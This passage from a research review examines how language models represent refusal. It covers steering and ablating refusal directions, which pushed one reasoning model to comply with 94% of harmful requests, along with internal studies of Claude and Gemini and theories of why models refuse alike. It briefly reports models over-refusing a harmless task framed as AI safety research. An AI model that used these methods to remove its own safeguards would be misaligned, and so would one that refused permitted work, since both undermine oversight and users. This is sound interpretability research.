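| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 8.7 points |
| Reasoning mode on and off, across four models | 2.0 points |

These figures describe how the models word their refusals, not how often they refuse. When the researchers collected replies from 13 of the models again, the feature rates changed by about 3 points on average. The Llama and reasoning differences are therefore no larger than the change between repeated runs, while the Qwen difference is clearly larger.

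In Qwen, apologies changed the most, appearing in 14% of the 8B model's refusals and 61% of the 32B model's. Both Llama models mostly gave short refusals without a reason. Li and colleagues conclude that size has inconsistent effects. This is likely because some developers use nearly the same refusal data at every size and others don't, but this comparison isn't enough to test that.

A word list that identifies refusals by their apologies would recognise more refusals by Qwen3 32B than by the 8B model, which could make the larger model seem harder to steer. If Labunets is right that the opening words of refusals shape the refusal direction, the two Qwen models might also differ internally for reasons unrelated to size.

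### Reasoning models

More training can change a model as much as more parameters can. Reasoning models are the main example. Their chain of thought becomes part of the input for the answer, so a refusal could depend on the activations, the written reasoning, or both.

*Beyond a Single Direction* separates the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to reason. The researchers estimated a refusal direction by difference-in-means and steered against it while varying how they handled the chain of thought. They tested the model on 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which the unmodified model refused.

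| Steering against refusal | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% to 43% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The range in the second row covers two directions, one estimated at the end of the request and the other at the end of the reasoning. The original chain of thought evidently helped to preserve refusal, because steering had much more effect once the researchers removed it. The last row shows that the reasoning text also has its own effect. A chain of thought written during steering led the model to comply with almost half of the requests even after steering had stopped.

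For at least some requests, the model resembles the "or" version of the toy model in the first section. Steering with the original reasoning changed the outcome for at most 43 requests, and the copied reasoning changed it for 48. Even if these requests did not overlap, they would total only 91, but the model answered 94 when both changed. So for at least three requests, neither change was enough alone. The true number is probably much higher, since either change alone is likely to be enough for some requests.

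The researchers conclude that activations and reasoning jointly carry refusal in reasoning models, but they tested only one such model. Reblitz-Richardson's result for GPT-OSS and the findings of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* are consistent with this conclusion. The judge in the DeepSeek experiment seems adequate for differences this large. On 50 hand-labelled replies, a safety classifier recognised 84% of the DeepSeek model's refusals, while a list of stock phrases recognised only 36%.

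The experiment has no matching run on an ordinary Llama model, so it can't show that the additional training is responsible. Any chat model might become harder to steer once its own text contains several sentences on why it should refuse. With the chain of thought removed, compliance was 70%, within the range that Wollschläger and colleagues found after ablation in ordinary chat models. This suggests that much of the resistance came from the chain of thought, though the two studies used different interventions and judges.

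Reasoning doesn't fully explain Winninger's results either. All four Qwen3 models write a chain of thought, but removing one direction still produced substantial compliance in the two smallest. Longer or more careful reasoning in the larger models might explain the difference. Winninger estimated each direction from activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and leaves the changes during reasoning to future work.

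### What a clean test of scale would need

Researchers would need models that differ only in size. The Pythia family comes close for pretraining, and the collection Chang and colleagues used includes models of 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. Both consist of base models, so researchers would have to give every size the same safety training, with the same variety of refusal openings.

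They would also need several pretraining runs at each size, because separately trained models of the same size can refuse differently. If runs vary as much as the Qwen3 models did around their trend in the concept audit, three runs at each of five sizes would narrow the uncertainty in the slope from about ±4.0 to about ±1.6 per doubling of model size.

The interventions would also have to be comparable. Scaling each vector to the length of the activations helps, but Wu and colleagues note that vectors scaled to the same proportion may still differ in effect. In their experiments, the effect of steering rose with strength and then fell as the output deteriorated, and it peaked at different strengths in different models. Small models may also fail sooner. Vu and Nguyen found that two 3B models often produced incoherent text under a form of steering that 7B to 14B models tolerated. A fair comparison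 would therefore report the effect across the full range of strengths for each model, along with the rate of coherent replies.

To find out whether refusal involves more directions in larger models, researchers should measure how many directions affect refusal on their own and how many they must remove together, using the same search at every size. They should choose layers by their effect on refusal, search the same number of layers in each model, and use open-ended requests instead of multiple-choice questions. The checklist in the section on comparisons covers the rest.

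Researchers could test the effect of heavier training by comparing a reasoning model with the chat model it came from. They could steer the reasoning model with its chain of thought fixed, removed and regenerated, as in the DeepSeek experiment, then insert the same refusing paragraph into the chat model's context and steer that model too. If the paragraph made the chat model as resistant to steering as the reasoning model, the resistance would come from the text, and the additional training would matter mainly because it teaches the model to write such text.

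## What is known about closed frontier models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their most capable models. Outsiders send text to these models through an app or a programming interface and receive text back. They can't record the activations needed to estimate a refusal direction, and can't ablate or add one, so they can't run the tests that support the existence claim in open models. Only the developers can run those tests, and everyone else has to rely on what the developers publish, on open models that resemble the closed ones, and on the replies that users receive.

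### What developers report about their own models

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they traced the model's response to a request for help making an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm feature that also responded to text about card theft, slurs and violence. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the refusal drew on a broad representation of harm, not one specific to drugs.

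The researchers also turned features up and down to see whether the output changed as expected. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up study of social bias, calls those experiments qualitative. In the test closest to difference-in-means, the researchers made steering vectors by subtracting average activations, with only one or two examples per concept. These vectors worked about as well as the features for two of seven concepts and failed for the other five. None of the seven was refusal, and averages over so few examples are noisy, so the failures aren't evidence against a refusal direction in Claude. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which steered refusal in a different model, notes that, as in the bias study, steering a feature changed the target behaviour but made the model worse at other things.

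Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied refusal in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They trained a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, few of which are active on any one prompt. This let them trace how features contributed to one another on a given prompt, from the first word of the reply back to the words of the request. They started from "I" because Claude's refusals very often begin with it. In their main example, a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and the model has to infer that mixing the two produces a toxic gas before it can refuse. The researchers checked the trace by disabling its main features in the original model.

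They then averaged each feature's influence over 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals, and these were strongly connected to one another. One group responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, mostly in ordinary text. These features feed into a second group, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a chat. This resembles the small shared core of features that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.

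Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is "more complicated than a single linear binary classifier", citing the work on refusal cones. This conclusion and the one-direction result can both be true of the same model. Suppose that three refusal features write (4, 3), (4, −3) and (4, 0) to the residual stream, and that later layers begin an apology whenever the first number exceeds 2. If harmful prompts activate the three features equally often, and harmless prompts average (0, 0), the difference-in-means is (4, 0). Ablating it turns the three outputs into (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0), and all the refusals stop. The toy model has three refusal features, but one direction controls refusal. Lindsey and colleagues describe their features as only weakly clustered into groups, so the features could still share a large component. They don't report removing a single difference-in-means direction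 and counting refusals, which would settle whether one direction controls refusal in Haiku.

Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. This agrees with Labunets's finding that ablation had almost no effect in OLMo-2 1B before post-training. However, a dictionary can only learn features that its training text activates, and refusals are rare in ordinary text, so the scarcity of refusal features in the dictionaries is weak evidence that the base model lacked them.

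The other finding is a separate circuit for questions the model can't answer. In Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore answers when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when the name is invented. Strengthening the "known answer" features for the invented name made the model name a sport at random. But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have any effect, so this account of the circuit is probably incomplete. Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds lie along similar directions in three open models. Haiku's two circuits might start from different features and likewise end in a similar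 direction.

The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head reads one word and not another. This matters particularly for refusal, because the traces would miss part of the mechanism if Haiku's refusals depend on attention heads as heavily as Qwen 1.8B's do. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. They released interactive versions of the traces, but outsiders can't run new ones.

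### Reading harm in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest one multiplies each token's activation by a learned direction w and averages the results over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

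This is close to measuring how far a prompt lies along a refusal direction, but the researchers fitted w to harmfulness labels rather than to whether the model refused. The table compares this probe with the one they selected for further experiments and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
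|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 0.3% |

The first column shows that one direction separates most short cyberattack requests from other prompts in a closed model. The second shows that this can generalise badly to long prompts, which bury a request in up to a million tokens of code. If 50 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −1, so the request barely affects the result. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Most studies of refusal in open models use short, single requests, so they haven't tested whether their directions still work on prompts of this length. But they usually measure the direction at the closing tokens of the chat template, after attention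 has gathered information from the whole prompt, so the averaging problem may not affect them in the same way.

None of this shows what makes Gemini refuse, because Kramár and colleagues study detection and don't change the activations. Bosco and Srinivasan also found a readable harm signal in base Mamba models, although base models rarely refuse. Kramár and colleagues withhold several details needed for replication, including the exact layer and the internal data, some of which comes from user traffic with personal information removed. In an appendix, they test the methods on open models and data.

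### A lens that works on open and closed models

The most recent study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic summarised for general readers in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to turn an activation into a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h at one token changes the final-layer activations at that token and later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J_ℓ. Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are

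scores = W J_ℓ h

where W is the matrix of the model's output vectors.

In a comparison of a model with its own base version, words for safety concerns appeared in the post-trained model's readout while it was still processing the user's message. This supports the view that post-training teaches a model to assess a request before it starts to reply, which open-model studies assume when they read refusal from the end of the prompt. The comparison doesn't show that a single direction carries the assessment. The lens gives unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search for a similar reason.

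The lens may be more useful for comparing models than for this finding. Comparing two models' refusal directions directly requires a map, which has the problems described in the section on transfer, whereas words provide a common set of labels. A developer could apply the lens to its model's refusal direction r by computing W J_ℓ r, and publish the top words without publishing the direction. Outsiders could do the same for open models, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* has already reproduced a small lens example on one. If both lists contained words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", the two directions would probably represent harm. If one list contained only the opening words of an apology, its direction would be closer to the output. The comparison would still be rough, because the lens covers only concepts that a single token can express.

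### The nearest open models

An open model that resembles closed models in capability may differ greatly from them in training, and vice versa. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma may share some training methods with the closed models of their developers, OpenAI and Google, but both are much smaller than those companies' leading models. The largest open models are closer in capability, but they come from other companies, which have their own safety data.

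Estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones measure only capability. Even if today's open models match the benchmark scores of closed models released a year earlier, that is evidence that the two refuse in the same way only if the refusal mechanism depends on capability. Results from open models suggest that it depends at least as much on other things. As the section on edited models showed, direction-based edits had very different effects on Qwen3 8B and 14B, and on two generations of OLMo. If a single developer's models differ this much, a match in benchmark scores is weak evidence of how a closed model refuses.

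Few of the interventions discussed so far were tested on models with more than 100 billion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues' study is the main exception, but its edit was deliberately narrow, its effect on the largest models was mixed, and it didn't test whether adding the direction causes refusals. The GPT-OSS results cover only the 20B version. So at the scale closest to closed frontier models, outsiders have some evidence that refusal can be partly removed but very little about its structure.

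Results from developers' own studies also have to be extrapolated to the flagship models and to models released since. These studies used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were the smaller, cheaper models in their ranges, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which was the middle one.

### What replies reveal about mechanisms

Anyone can test how a closed model behaves, but similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes an informal test that ran the same 100 prompts three times on several models. Adding that phrase to a harmless task increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Gemini Flash didn't refuse, though some of its outputs were incomplete or poor, and a newer Claude model completed the task. The two models that refused more could have produced the same refusals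 whether both had learned to treat the phrase as a sign of danger, or one reacted to the word "safety" because it is common in refusal training data and the other to the combination of research and possible misuse.

Differences in behaviour are more informative than similarities. If two models compute refusal in the same way from the same information, they should refuse the same prompts, apart from chance. So if one reliably refuses a prompt that the other reliably answers, some part of the computation differs, even if only the threshold. Agreement on any number of prompts can't prove that the computation is the same, because the models might differ on the next one. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from its replies to 50 prompts, so tests that use only a model's replies can be quite sensitive to differences between otherwise similar models. Researchers could apply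 the same approach to closed models, using prompts that vary one feature at a time, such as the wording or the harm described.

### Refusals that don't come from the model

A closed model's reply comes from a service that may add a system prompt, screen requests before the model answers, check the answer, or send a request to another model. Kramár and colleagues say that separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, because training models to refuse isn't robust enough on its own. Their own design combines a probe with a language model that takes more compute, and uses the language model only when the probe's score is neither very low nor very high. In their tests, passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either classifier for everything, though the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now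 runs on Gemini.

Anthropic describes stricter biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5. At launch, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, although it expected this to affect many harmless questions. During that period, neither a refusal nor an answer to a biology question was good evidence of how Fable 5 itself would have responded.

If a service blocks a share *s* of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share *m* of those that reach it, users see a refusal rate of

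s + (1 − s)m

Three quite different services can therefore look the same from outside.

| Share blocked by the service (s) | Share the model refuses of the rest (m) | Refusals that users see | Refusals that users would see if the model never refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

In the third case, the model may have no refusal mechanism. The same formula applies to harmless requests. If a service blocked every prompt flagged by Kramár and colleagues' selected probe, it would block about one in fifteen harmless security questions, even if the model was willing to answer all of them. This is a problem for any study that attributes over-refusal in closed models to their training.

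Probes also complicate the meaning of "refusal direction". In a service that blocks prompts with a linear probe, a direction in the model's activation space determines whether the user gets an answer. But because the probe only reads the activations, the model's own computation may not use that direction, and the model might have answered without the block. In that case, the direction would fail the ablation test for refusal in the model alone, even though the service depends on it.

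### The case for and against extrapolating

The best argument for extrapolating from open models is that the finding has held across many developers, sizes and designs. Some of those models came from Google and OpenAI, which also build closed models. Training methods also seem to overlap. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals very often start with "I", and Labunets found that uniform openings concentrate refusal along one direction. If that result holds in larger models, Haiku should have a dominant refusal direction. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku also resemble those in Gemma 2 and Llama-3, which is better evidence than behaviour alone because it comes from inside a closed model.

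However, Arditi and colleagues' warning that their findings may not extend to proprietary models still applies, because their sample could not have included one. Closed developers also have reasons to train differently, since they face constant attempts to defeat their safeguards. Some training methods, such as extended refusals, can make refusal survive a direction-based edit. Outsiders don't know whether closed developers use such methods, and they can't assume that a model's internal organisation stays the same as it grows. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features across languages as a smaller model does. That result isn't about refusal, and more sharing could make refusal in large models simpler, but it shows that findings about small models don't always hold for larger ones.

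Closed models very probably represent harm in a form that a simple classifier can detect, because Kramár and colleagues measured this in Gemini. Adding some direction would probably make most closed chat models refuse harmless requests, since this has worked in nearly every open chat model where researchers have tested it properly. Ablating one direction is much less certain to remove most of their refusals. Ablation gave weak results in several open models, including the larger Qwen3 models, and developers could change this result through training more easily than the other two.

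Developers could settle much of this without revealing how their safeguards work. Kramár and colleagues thank the team behind a "helpful-only" version of Gemini, a model trained to assist without the usual refusals. Google could estimate a difference-in-means direction in the ordinary version and check whether the helpful-only version has a similar one. It could also measure how much ablating the direction lowers refusal in the ordinary version, compared with ablating a matched control direction. It would need to publish only the refusal rates and the similarity between the two directions. To cover the flagship models, it would have to run these tests on at least two sizes.

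## Why separately trained models might refuse in similar ways

In most open chat models that researchers have studied, including a few without attention, a single direction controls much of refusal. This has at least five possible explanations. Similar training text may give models similar concepts of harm. Base models may already refuse before safety training. A single control for refusal may be the easiest mechanism for training to build. Models may share data and designs. A common research method may make different models look alike. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

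### Shared concepts of harm

Separately trained models might refuse in similar ways because training on broad collections of human text leads them to represent the world similarly, including the concept of harm, and safety training then connects that concept to refusal. If so, a model should represent harm before any safety training. A map between two models' representations, fitted on unrelated text, should also match one model's refusal direction to the other's, even if their developers used different safety data.

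Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a general form of the first premise in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks become more capable, they converge on one statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data for different purposes. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for a network that has to solve more tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

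Huh and colleagues mainly compared models by their nearest neighbours. For each item in a dataset, they listed the ten other items whose activations were closest to its own in each model, then calculated what share of the two lists overlapped. To compare language models with vision models, they used captions and the matching images. The overlap rose as the language models improved, but the best pairs reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

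*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that other common measures give high scores by chance. Measures that compare all the distances between items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give higher scores when activations have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs (1,024 for two 32-layer models and 6,400 for two 80-layer models), which raises the best score expected by chance.

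To correct for both effects, they shuffled which item in one model went with which item in the other and recomputed the score many times. They then rescaled the original score *s* using τ, the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed:

corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 into 0.20 when τ = 0.25. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

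This dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can alone remove the trend, so CKA's decline doesn't rule out global convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

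The outcome matters for refusal because two models can agree about which prompts are neighbours without having corresponding refusal directions. Suppose two toy models represent each prompt as two numbers. Each model has two prompts on each of four topics, and places the two prompts on a topic at almost the same point.

| Topic | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (harmful) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
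| Hacking (harmful) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Cooking (harmless) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Gardening (harmless) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |

Every prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is perfect. In A, the harmful and harmless averages differ by (10, 0), which separates the two groups. In B, both averages are (5, 5), so their difference is zero and gives no harm direction.

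Experiments on refusal itself provide better evidence. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* reports partial transfer through ordinary questions, which is more than neighbour overlap would guarantee and supports the prediction about unrelated text. Probes also detect a harm signal in base Mamba models, which supports the prediction about pretraining.

Models that share concepts can make different decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to the computation that turns it into an answer. If this is also true of refusal, two models could recognise harm in the same way and still refuse different requests.

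### Refusal before safety training

A stronger explanation is that models learn to refuse during pretraining, as well as learning what is harmful. People decline requests in stories, forums and advice columns, and a base model trained on such text may learn to decline too. Post-training would then only need to strengthen the behaviour. If so, base models should sometimes refuse, and the direction that controls these refusals should also control refusal in the chat model.

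Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the chat model's refusal direction in the base model nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, and adding it made the base model refuse harmless requests.

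*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat model, and found that it mostly failed. The final chat version of Llama-3.1 8B refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but ablating the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% when its own direction was added. The paper reports the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which Kissane and colleagues also tested.

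The results are compatible if post-training keeps the base model's signal and adds a larger new one. Suppose each model represents a prompt as two numbers. The base model refuses when the first number exceeds 3.5, while the chat model refuses when the sum of the two exceeds 6. Harmful prompts average (4, 0) in the base model and (4, 8) in the chat model, and harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both.

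| Intervention | Result in the base model | Result in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the base direction, (4, 0) | (0, 0), so it answers | (0, 8), so it still refuses |
| Ablate the chat direction, (4, 8) | (3.2, −1.6), so it answers | (0, 0), so it answers |
| Add the base direction to a harmless prompt | (4, 0), so it refuses | (4, 0), so it answers |
| Add the chat direction to a harmless prompt | (4, 8), so it refuses | (4, 8), so it refuses |

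The chat model's refusal direction works in both models, but the base model's works only in the base model. Post-training has reinforced an existing mechanism here, but most of the chat model's refusal signal is new. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, by contrast, the base model's direction for true and false statements changed the chat model's answers about as well as the chat model's own direction did. Post-training evidently leaves the directions for some concepts largely intact, so the change in the refusal direction needs its own explanation.

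It is unclear whether the base models learned to refuse from ordinary text. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's. A base model trained this way may have seen many chatbot refusals. Kissane and colleagues had included LLaMA 1 7B because its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, and the older Pythia 12B refused 13%.

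LLaMA 1 refused differently from the other models. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's direction often produced replies that claimed not to understand the request, and ablation didn't stop the base model's refusals. Pretraining on ordinary text can thus produce some refusals, but LLaMA 1 provides no evidence that pretraining produces the single direction found in later chat models. LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the other models, which could instead explain why it refused differently.

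### The easiest solution for training

Training may also favour a single switch because models have to learn so little to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". Making the base versions begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one.

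To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each next word *w*, using the KL divergence:

Σ_w p_chat(w) log(p_chat(w) / p_base(w))

If only two opening words are possible, and the chat model opens with the refusal word 98% of the time and the base model 2% of the time, the divergence between them is about 3.7. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

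The training signal explains part of the similarity. The loss for each word of a refusal pushes up that word's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A base model might give the opening "I" a probability of 0.02, but give each later word 0.8 once the refusal has started. The push is then 0.98 on the opening and 0.2 on each later word. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result for models that tend to continue in the way a reply began, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also points to gradients that shrink along the reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers often penalise a model for moving away from its base version, which favours changing as few tokens as possible.

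A shallow change in the reply doesn't by itself imply a single direction inside the model, so the argument also relies on Labunets's finding that uniform openings concentrate refusal along one direction. The combined explanation predicts that ordinary safety training will produce one dominant direction in any model, and that longer or more varied refusals will weaken it.

Several studies found that unusual training makes refusal less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced safety training in stages and measured how much it reduced the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the usual training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained models to assess a request before replying, which spread the effect of training across the assessment instead of the first few tokens. Neither result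 shows whether the number of refusal directions changed. Labunets's experiment with varied openings measured this, but only in a 1B model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three kinds of safety training on the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The three were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training with written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but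 rose gradually after training with reasoning.

This fits the idea that the form of a refusal shapes how a model computes it, and the pattern appears in models from three developers. But a gradual rise over layers doesn't show that refusal uses more directions, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't count them. Models with similar refusal directions can also differ in safety. On one set of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, the Llama model complied with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after ORPO, although the two versions had relatively close directions.

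### Common ancestry

Models may also refuse alike because their developers used the same public safety datasets, similar transformer designs, and replies written by earlier chat models. If so, models that share more of these should refuse more alike, and a model that shares none of them should refuse less like the others.

This is hard to test, mainly because developers keep training data secret. Kim and Kim note that the developers of the chat models they examined don't disclose their safety data, so nobody can tell which differences between the models come from it. Those differences can be large, and one Mistral 7B release complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found similar vocabularies among models of the same family, but had to assume that the models' training data overlapped. Son and colleagues trained their own versions of three models, partly because differences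 between released models might reflect training history rather than how refusal works.

Architecture alone can make networks look similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained models, but 0.612 between trained ones. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on which words a text contains, so texts that share words probably produce similar activations in any such model. Some of the similarity between trained transformers may therefore come from their architecture rather than their training. But architecture can't be the main reason models have a refusal direction, because untrained models don't refuse, and Bosco and Srinivasan found a working refusal direction in a model without attention.

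Copied chatbot text is a plausible source of similar *styles* of refusal. Kissane and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused in the manner of a chat model, while LLaMA 1 didn't. Copied text explains refusal itself less well, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia also refuse. The closest test of the role of safety data is by Chang and colleagues, who found that replacing the data barely changed how much pretraining runs differed. However, their test measured behaviour, not directions. Experiments meant to vary the safety data also tend to draw on the same few sources. In this case, the replacement was another mixture of public datasets, including BeaverTails, a collection of safety prompts that Nguyen and colleagues also used.

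### An artefact of the method

Finally, some of the agreement may come from the researchers' tools, since difference-in-means always returns a vector. But this explanation also has to account for the ablation and addition results of Arditi and colleagues.

Suppose that at some layer, activations are ν + e on harmless prompts and ν + r + e on harmful ones, where e is the variation between prompts and has the same distribution in both groups. The two groups then differ only by a shift of r. Ablating r̂, the direction of r, removes this shift and gives both groups the same distribution, so later layers that compute only from these activations can't refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Adding r to the activations on harmless prompts gives them the same distribution as those on harmful prompts, so the model refuses both equally often.

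Both tests succeed here even if the later layers combine a hundred features in a complicated way. Passing them shows that one shift is enough to move prompts between the two groups, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on a single number inside the model. This could happen for many concepts, and the truthfulness direction described above passes a similar test. The assumption holds better when the prompts within each group are more uniform, and many studies use the same uniform sets. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and Bosco and Srinivasan both contrast AdvBench with Alpaca, and Nguyen and colleagues reuse prompts from Arditi and colleagues.

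If this explanation is right, the single direction should work less well as the prompts become more varied. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* fits this prediction, because its general safety direction worked poorly on a mixture of categories. Steering along four of the paper's directions also produced different styles of refusal, so one direction may capture whether a model refuses but not how.

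But the agreement can't be wholly an artefact of the method, because the method sometimes fails. Ablation failed in the LLaMA 1 base model, and in a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B, ablating the model's own direction lowered refusal only from 99% to 79%. Ablation's success in so many released chat models therefore reflects something about those models, even if only that they separate ordinary harmful and harmless requests by a simple shift.

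### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what each explanation predicts in six cases. "No change" means the result should look like that of an ordinary released chat model.

| Case | Shared concepts | Refusal before safety training | Easiest solution | Common ancestry | Artefact | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before safety training | Harm signal, but few refusals | Refusals along a direction that the chat model keeps | No dominant refusal direction | Refusals only if the corpus contains chatbot text | A vector exists, but it may have no effect | Yes, with mixed results |
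| Corpus without chatbot text | No change | No change if ordinary text teaches refusal | No change | Less like other models | No change | One case, LLaMA 1, which was also less capable |
| Corpus with harmful topics filtered out | Weaker harm direction and poorer transfer | Weaker early refusals | Still one direction | Less like other models | No change | Not reliably; the SmolLM2 study had a doubtful estimate of the direction |
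| Unusual safety data, such as varied or reasoned refusals | Same harm concept underneath | Early direction remains | Less concentrated refusal | Less like other models | No change on standard prompts | Partly: varied openings in one 1B model, reasoning in three 8B to 9B models |
| Different architecture, same data | Directions correspond | Directions correspond | One direction, which need not correspond | Less alike if design matters | One direction | No; existing comparisons change the data as well |
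| Direction estimated from more varied prompts | No change | No change | Little change | No change | One direction becomes inadequate | Partly, in three models |

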